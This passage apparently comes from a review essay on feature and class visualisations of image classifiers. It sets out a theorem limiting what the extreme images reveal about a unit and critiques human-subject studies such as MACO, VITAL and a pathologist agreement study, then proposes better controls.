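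According to the theorem, for most kinds of function, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than half the range between the lowest and highest values. For any function of such a kind, there is another of the same kind that has the same two extreme images and values, but on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some image. The user also cannot reliably tell whether a new image's value is closer to the highest or the lowest.

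The table shows when the extremes are enough to guarantee a correct prediction. "Linear" here allows an added constant, as in the class score.

| What the user knows about the function | Exact value | Approximate value | Closer to the highest or lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network that fits some set of training data best | No | No | No |
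| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | No | Only if L is small |
| It is linear in pieces | No | No | No |
| It is monotonic: it never falls, or never rises, as the inputs increase | No | No | No |
| It is convex: it never lies above a straight line between two of its points | No | No | No |
| It is linear with several inputs | No | No | No |
| It is linear with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
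| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the worst error is at least a quarter of the range, instead of at least half, so a clever rule might do somewhat better than the midpoint, but it still can't give an arbitrarily close approximation.

A function with one input shows why the extremes reveal so little. Let x be the share of an image that black spots cover, from 0 to 1, and let A and B be two possible dalmatian units. Each unit's activation rises with x along two straight line segments.

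- A rises slowly from 0 to 0.01 as x goes from 0 to 0.99, then shoots up to 1.
- B shoots up from 0 to 0.99 as x goes from 0 to 0.01, then rises slowly to 1.

| Share of the image with spots, x | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so they have the same visualisation, an image full of spots. At x = 0.5, A hardly responds and B responds almost fully. Someone who had seen only the extremes would minimise the worst-case error by guessing 0.5, which is wrong by 0.495 for either unit. The proof uses a similar pair whose responses differ by the full range at the halfway point, which gives the error of exactly one half.

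It isn't necessary to build a strange network to get such functions. Two rectified hidden units are enough for A:

A(x) = (1/99) max(x, 0) + (99 − 1/99) max(x − 0.99, 0)

The example also bears on step 3. Suppose spots cover between 30% and 60% of every dalmatian photograph. Over that range, the value of each unit rises by only 0.003. Spots do raise the response of both units, as step 3 requires, but only by a negligible amount, whereas the visualisation would suggest that spots matter a great deal.

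### Linear units and limits on the slope

One row of the table seems to contradict the earlier result that a linear class unit's visualisation is its own weights displayed as a picture. The results differ because the theorem limits each pixel value separately. The best image therefore makes every pixel with a positive weight as bright as possible and every pixel with a negative weight as dark as possible, so it shows the signs of the weights but not their sizes.

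With two pixels whose values run from 0 to 1, a unit that computes 0.99x₁ + 0.01(1 − x₂) and one that computes 0.01x₁ + 0.99(1 − x₂) both have their highest value, 1, at (1, 0) and their lowest, 0, at (0, 1). For the image (1, 1), the first gives 0.99 and the second 0.01. If pixel values were unbounded, the 2013 method would produce different images for the two units, because its penalty λ‖I‖² would make each pixel's value in the best image proportional to its weight. *Don't trust your eyes* acknowledges that such a penalty can make linear functions predictable. The row for linear functions therefore doesn't undermine the 2013 method in the linear case, though a deep network isn't linear in its pixels.

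A limit on the slope can also help. If f rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and its slope never exceeds 1.2, its value at x = 0.5 must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With a limit of 2 or more, that value could be anything from 0 to 1. Units A and B have slopes of up to 99. Ordinary image classifiers are also very steep in places, since tiny changes to an image can alter their answer. Adversarial training tends to reduce this steepness, so visualisations of robust networks may be more reliable guides to those networks. But the limit has to be small relative to the distance between the two extreme images, and a trained network may not meet this condition.

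### How far the theorem applies to trained class units

The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. It shows that for any unit there could be another with the same extremes and different behaviour, but not that training is likely to produce both. The paper acknowledges this and leaves the likelihood as an open problem. It also points out that its counterexamples are very simple functions, so one can't dismiss them as bizarre constructions that training would never reach.

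A function belongs in the row for trained networks if it is the best fit to some set of training data, whatever that data is. Training on data in which the correct answer stays near 0 until spots cover 99% of the image could produce unit A. No network that learned to recognise ImageNet's photographs of dalmatians would need to behave like that. The theorem therefore shows that knowing a unit has been trained isn't enough, but it doesn't cover what someone might infer from knowing that the unit was trained on ImageNet.

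Trained units may well be more regular than A and B, and some may be more regular than others. The authors looked for evidence of this in 84 hidden units of Inception-V1, using earlier measurements of how well people could interpret each unit. They started gradient ascent from photographs that strongly activate a unit and measured the angle between the directions of successive steps. Units whose direction changed less at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The distance between the whole path and a straight line was unrelated to interpretability (0.02). The authors call the evidence preliminary, and the correlation would account for only a small part of the differences in interpretability between units.

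Users of class visualisations also have information that the theorem leaves out, because they know the label and can look at photographs. Someone who knows that a unit stands for dalmatians, in a network that usually recognises dalmatians, can reject unit A because it would miss nearly all of them. But the label and the network's accuracy are enough to reject unit A without a visualisation.

Photographs can add much more than the label if one measures the unit's response to them. A gallery of the highest-scoring photographs does not restore the guarantee, since two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave differently near them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploration and for forming hypotheses, not for confirming them. In the example, the image full of spots suggests that spots matter, but it can't show how many a dalmatian needs. One photograph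 with spots over half its area would show whether the unit is A or B, because A gives it 0.005 and B gives it 0.995.

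## Whether people can predict a class unit's response from the images

Step 4 of the inference is that a person can use the pattern in a class visualisation to predict how the unit responds to other images. Studies with human participants often test whether people can name the class in the picture, which is easier. Someone may recognise a dumbbell without knowing which part of a dumbbell photograph raises the dumbbell score.

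The three hypothetical dumbbell units from the discussion of arms show the difference. Gradient ascent could produce nearly the same image for all three, a dumbbell in a hand, and everyone would name it correctly. In a prediction test, people would instead see two copies of a photograph, one with the arm covered and one with the dumbbell covered, and have to say which scores higher.

| Points for the dumbbell and the arm | Score with the arm covered | Score with the dumbbell covered | Copy with the higher score |
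|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 4 | 12 | 4 | the one that shows the dumbbell |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 7 | neither |
| 7 and 12 | 7 | 12 | the one that shows the arm |

A person who relies on the class name would always choose the copy that shows the dumbbell, which is right for the first unit but wrong for the last. A naming test gives the same result for all three units, so it can't show whether an image helps people predict the response.

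### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* reports the first of two experiments that set the method for later work. It tests hidden units of Inception-V1, where a unit is one filter's activation averaged over all positions. In the main version, participants saw reference images at the sides of the screen, some that excite the unit very strongly and some very little. Two ImageNet photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, appeared in the middle. Participants chose the photograph they expected to excite the unit, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the answer.

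In the first round, ten people chose correctly in 82% of trials when the reference images were synthetic ones made by the Fourier method, and in 92% when they were photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

A second round with 23 people found no significant difference between laypeople and participants who knew convolutional networks. When participants saw only one high-activation reference image and no low-activation ones, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Papers often present class visualisations this way, with one image per class.

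The synthetic images contain useful information, since 82% is far above chance, but a few photographs would have been more useful and much easier to produce. The researchers used photographs in the test because people use networks on photographs, and step 4 also concerns photographs. This choice may have given the example photographs an unfair advantage over the synthetic images.

The researchers made the task as easy as possible to find the most that the images could contribute. Two photographs from opposite ends of a unit's range often show different things, so a rough idea such as "something furry" may be enough to tell them apart. We therefore can't infer from the 82% whether people could rank two photographs with middling activations, although Oikarinen and Weng found that such photographs account for most of a hidden channel's effect.

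### Choosing between two covered copies

If optimisation separates causes from the things that accompany them, as *Feature Visualization* claims, people who have seen synthetic images should be better at judging which part of a photograph matters than people who have seen only photographs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this prediction with 323 online workers, again on hidden units of Inception-V1. They prepared each trial as follows:

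1. Take an ImageNet photograph that strongly excites the unit.
2. Cover part of it with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels, about a sixth of a 224 × 224 image, and try every position.
3. Keep the copy with the lowest activation and the copy with the highest.
4. Show both copies, and ask which one excites the unit more.

Both copies come from the same photograph, so recognising its general subject isn't enough. Each of five groups saw a different kind of reference image, and the analysis covers 50 people per group.

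| Reference images | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% to 67% |

The abstract gives 68% for the synthetic images, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. Synthetic images helped a little compared with no references, but no more than photographs did. Inattention among online workers can't explain this, because the two first authors also answered every trial and did about equally well with each kind of reference. So even if optimisation separates the features that cause a unit's response from those that only accompany them, these participants gained no measurable advantage from it.

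People who saw no references still scored 60%. Zimmermann and colleagues describe several rules that someone could follow without knowing anything about the unit, such as choosing the copy whose square is further from the centre or the copy that leaves more of the main object visible. When they applied the second rule by hand, they had very low confidence in 58 of 180 trials, for instance because the photograph had no main object. That rule should work much better for a class unit, since the unit stands for a kind of object and the photograph usually shows one clearly.

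### The test on class units

Fel and colleagues used the same task to compare their method, MACO, with the Fourier method, this time on class units from VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT. The 19 classes included peacock, llama, cowboy boot, computer mouse and broccoli.

The task can be easy for such units. In a pilot study with 42 people, the researchers placed one square where it lowered the class score most and the other where it left the score highest. The second square often covered only background. People who saw no visualisations were right in 83% of trials, presumably because they chose the copy in which they could still see the object.

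For the main study, the researchers therefore moved the second square so that it covered either an object of another class in the same photograph or a different part of the same object. They recruited 191 people, excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance, and analysed the other 174. Each person judged all 19 classes for all three networks, 57 trials in total, without being told the answers. One group saw four Fourier images for each unit. Two groups saw four MACO images, one with the transparency mask and the other without it. The last group saw a blank space.

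The paper reports the results as differences in log-odds. If p is the probability of a right answer, the log-odds are log[p / (1 − p)], so a difference of 0.69 doubles the odds. The last column of the table below converts the differences into percentages, assuming that the group without visualisations was right 60% of the time, as in the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues.

| Group | Log-odds above no visualisation | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy, starting from 60% |
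|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 0.26 | 1.3 | 66% |
| MACO with the mask | 0.69 | 2.0 | 75% |
| MACO without the mask | 0.92 | 2.5 | 79% |

The value of 0.26 follows from the paper's other differences, since the two MACO groups exceeded the Fourier group by 0.43 and 0.66. Both MACO groups did significantly better than the Fourier group and the group without visualisations, which did not differ significantly from each other.

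The Fourier images may still have helped. The standard error of the other differences is 0.13. If it is similar here, the difference of 0.26 is about two standard errors, which is not enough for significance after correcting for six comparisons between four groups. But it is close to the log-odds difference of 0.30 in the experiment on hidden units, where accuracy rose from 60% to 67%. Together the two studies suggest that Fourier images help people slightly.

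The transparency mask did not measurably help. The MACO group without it did slightly better than the MACO group with it, but the difference was not significant.

People found ViT the hardest network to predict. The odds of a right answer were 1.6 times as high for ResNet50 as for ViT, and 1.4 times as high for VGG16. Fel and colleagues conclude that ViT is harder to interpret, but they estimated the same differences between networks for all four groups, including the group that saw a blank space. Letting the differences vary by group did not improve the analysis by their criterion, though the two versions were almost tied. The ViT trials may therefore have been harder regardless of the visualisations, for example because the squares covered less obvious parts of the photographs.

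This is the most direct evidence for step 4. The MACO images helped people predict how a class unit would respond to a change in a photograph, and the benefit was not small. But no group saw photographs as references, although photographs had done better than Fourier images in the first experiment on hidden units. There was also no group that received only the class name.

### Rating and naming the images

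Görgün and colleagues tested VITAL, which matches activations to those of photographs, with 58 volunteers. Their study had three parts:

- Participants read the name of a class and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image reflected it, for ten classes.
- For ten hidden units, they saw pieces of photographs that strongly excite the unit, and rated how well each synthetic image matched them.
- They saw nine class visualisations without any name and described each in a word or a short phrase. A language program then measured how close each description was to the name of the class.

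VITAL did best in all three parts. In the first two, it received about ten times as many high ratings (4 or 5) as the other methods. In the third, its typical similarity to the right name was more than 0.2 higher than theirs. The weakest 5% of its images reached a similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the given word biases the first part, because it tells people what they are supposed to see. A more basic problem is that the participants made no prediction about a class unit that could turn out to be wrong. A rating of 5 for "dumbbell" means that the picture looks like a dumbbell, and a picture from a sports catalogue, made without any network, would get the same rating.

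Free naming avoids the bias and is a better test of whether people recognise the class. But the correct answer is still the name of the class, so the test doesn't show which features the unit uses. All three dumbbell units in the first example would pass. VITAL has a further advantage, because its basic form doesn't use the weights of the class unit, so its score would stay high whatever those weights were.

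The matching task is closer to a unit's behaviour because its photographs excite the unit, but people still judge resemblance rather than predict a response. VITAL also makes its images for hidden units from the same kind of photograph pieces, so the images should resemble the photographs.

The appendix to the VITAL paper adds a small prediction study with covered photographs, in which 42 people judged four class units and nine hidden units of ResNet50. The results for the class units were:

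| Method | Right answers | Average confidence (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 2.81 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 2.62 |
| MACO | 92.9% | 2.51 |
| Fourier method | 90.5% | 2.45 |

For the hidden units, VITAL reached 95.2%, MACO 88.9% and the Fourier method 87.3%. Görgün and colleagues see the results as confirmation that VITAL makes networks easier to interpret, but the class-unit figures support this only weakly. The class-unit percentages fit 42 answers per method, so the gap between VITAL and the Fourier method would be four answers. If the two methods were equally good and people made four mistakes in total, all four would fall on the same method about 12% of the time.

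The study also reports no result for people who saw no visualisations. In the pilot by Fel and colleagues, people without visualisations were right 83% of the time, so even 90% accuracy may be only a modest improvement.

VITAL's 100% score is a reason to doubt that the trials required knowledge of the class units. If the images came from VITAL's basic form, they contained no information about those units' weights, and people could have answered perfectly just by recognising the class.

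### Four pathologists

ImageNet classes are mostly everyday objects, which people may recognise from very few clues, so medical images are a harder test. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, made class visualisations for a transformer that classifies microscope images of tissue. The transformer assigns each image to one of nine classes from the large bowel, including fat, mucus, smooth muscle and tumour, with 92% accuracy. They made the visualisations by gradient ascent on the class score, using waves as in the Fourier method.

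Four pathologists looked at real tissue images and at the class visualisations. They gave each one of the nine names or marked it as uncertain. The study measures how far they agreed with one another by Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A is the share of pairs of answers that agree, averaged over the images, and A₀ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. κ was 0.75 for the real images and 0.31 for the class visualisations. If the pathologists had used all nine names equally often, A₀ would be 1/9, and these values would mean that two pathologists agreed on about 78% of the real images and 39% of the synthetic ones.

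Fat, lymphocytes, normal mucosa and tumour remained fairly recognisable in the class visualisations, but the pathologists often disagreed about smooth muscle and the connective tissue around tumours, which both contain spindle-shaped cells and take up the same pink stain. For a second model, which covered eleven types of cancer, the pathologists agreed less on the real images than they had for the first model, and less still on the class visualisations. They read some of the breast cancer visualisations as kidney cancer, for example.

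Gustav and colleagues attribute much of the ambiguity in the model's representations to real similarities between tissues. This may explain which classes the pathologists confused, but not the drop from 0.75 to 0.31, because the nine classes were the same in both cases. The pathologists also agreed more (κ = 0.58) about activation atlas images, which the researchers had matched to average activations for real tissue. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the way class visualisations are made.

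The authors treat agreement as a measure of how consistently the experts interpret the images, not as validation of the model. Four experts can agree on a name and all be wrong about what raises the score. Disagreement is more informative for step 4, because a pathologist who sees muscle in an image and one who sees connective tissue would expect the unit to respond to different things. If trained observers don't agree on what a class visualisation shows, they can't reliably use it to predict the unit's response.

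### How much the class name explains

In the test by Fel and colleagues, people shown a blank screen didn't know which class the unit stood for. Suppose a photograph shows a computer mouse beside a keyboard, and people choose between a copy that hides the mouse and one that hides the keyboard. Somebody who sees a mouse in the visualisation will choose the right copy, but so will somebody who has only read the words "computer mouse", so the visualisation has helped only by identifying the class.

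The name is less useful when both squares cover parts of the same object, such as the head and tail of a peacock. In these trials, a visualisation could reveal something that the name doesn't. The reported results combine these trials with those that have two objects, so we can't tell which trials the benefit came from.

A simple calculation shows that the name could account for all of it. Suppose that half of the trials are of each kind, and that people without any information are right 60% of the time in both. If the name raises their accuracy to 95% in trials with two objects and doesn't help at all in the others, the average is

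(95% + 60%) / 2 = 77.5%

This is a rise of 0.83 in log-odds, which falls between the rises of 0.69 and 0.92 in the two MACO groups. The percentages are invented but seem plausible. The same explanation would account for MACO's lead over the Fourier method if people recognise the class more easily in MACO images. CLIP, at least, correctly classified nearly twice as many MACO images as Fourier images when Görgün and colleagues made both from ResNet50.

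Anyone who makes a class visualisation already knows the name of the class, so a useful experiment would measure how much the image improves predictions made from the name alone. This requires two more groups of participants.

| | Without the class name | With the class name |
|---|---|---|
| No visualisation | In the MACO study | Needed |
| Visualisation | In the MACO study | Needed |

The difference between the two groups in the right-hand column would measure what people learn from the image beyond the label. If both groups were right in 78% of trials, the visualisation would have added nothing to the label, even if it helped people who didn't know the name. Researchers could get part of the answer without new participants by going through the existing trials, always choosing the copy that leaves more of the named object visible, and counting how often this is right.

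Another control would swap the images between networks. If people predicted the responses of VGG16's peacock unit as well from ViT's peacock image as from VGG16's own, they would have learned about peacocks in general from the images, not about VGG16.

The hardest trials would be those where the class name leads to the wrong answer. The photographs of feeders that Neuhaus and colleagues collected suggest a way to make them. Researchers could take photographs of a hummingbird at a feeder, cover the bird in one copy and the feeder in the other, and keep the pairs in which covering the feeder lowers the hummingbird score more than covering the bird does. A person who relied on the name would get all of these wrong. The researchers would have to mix them with ordinary trials, so that participants couldn't succeed by always choosing against the name. If people who had seen the visualisation then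 chose correctly in both kinds of trial, they would have learned something about the unit that they couldn't learn from its label.
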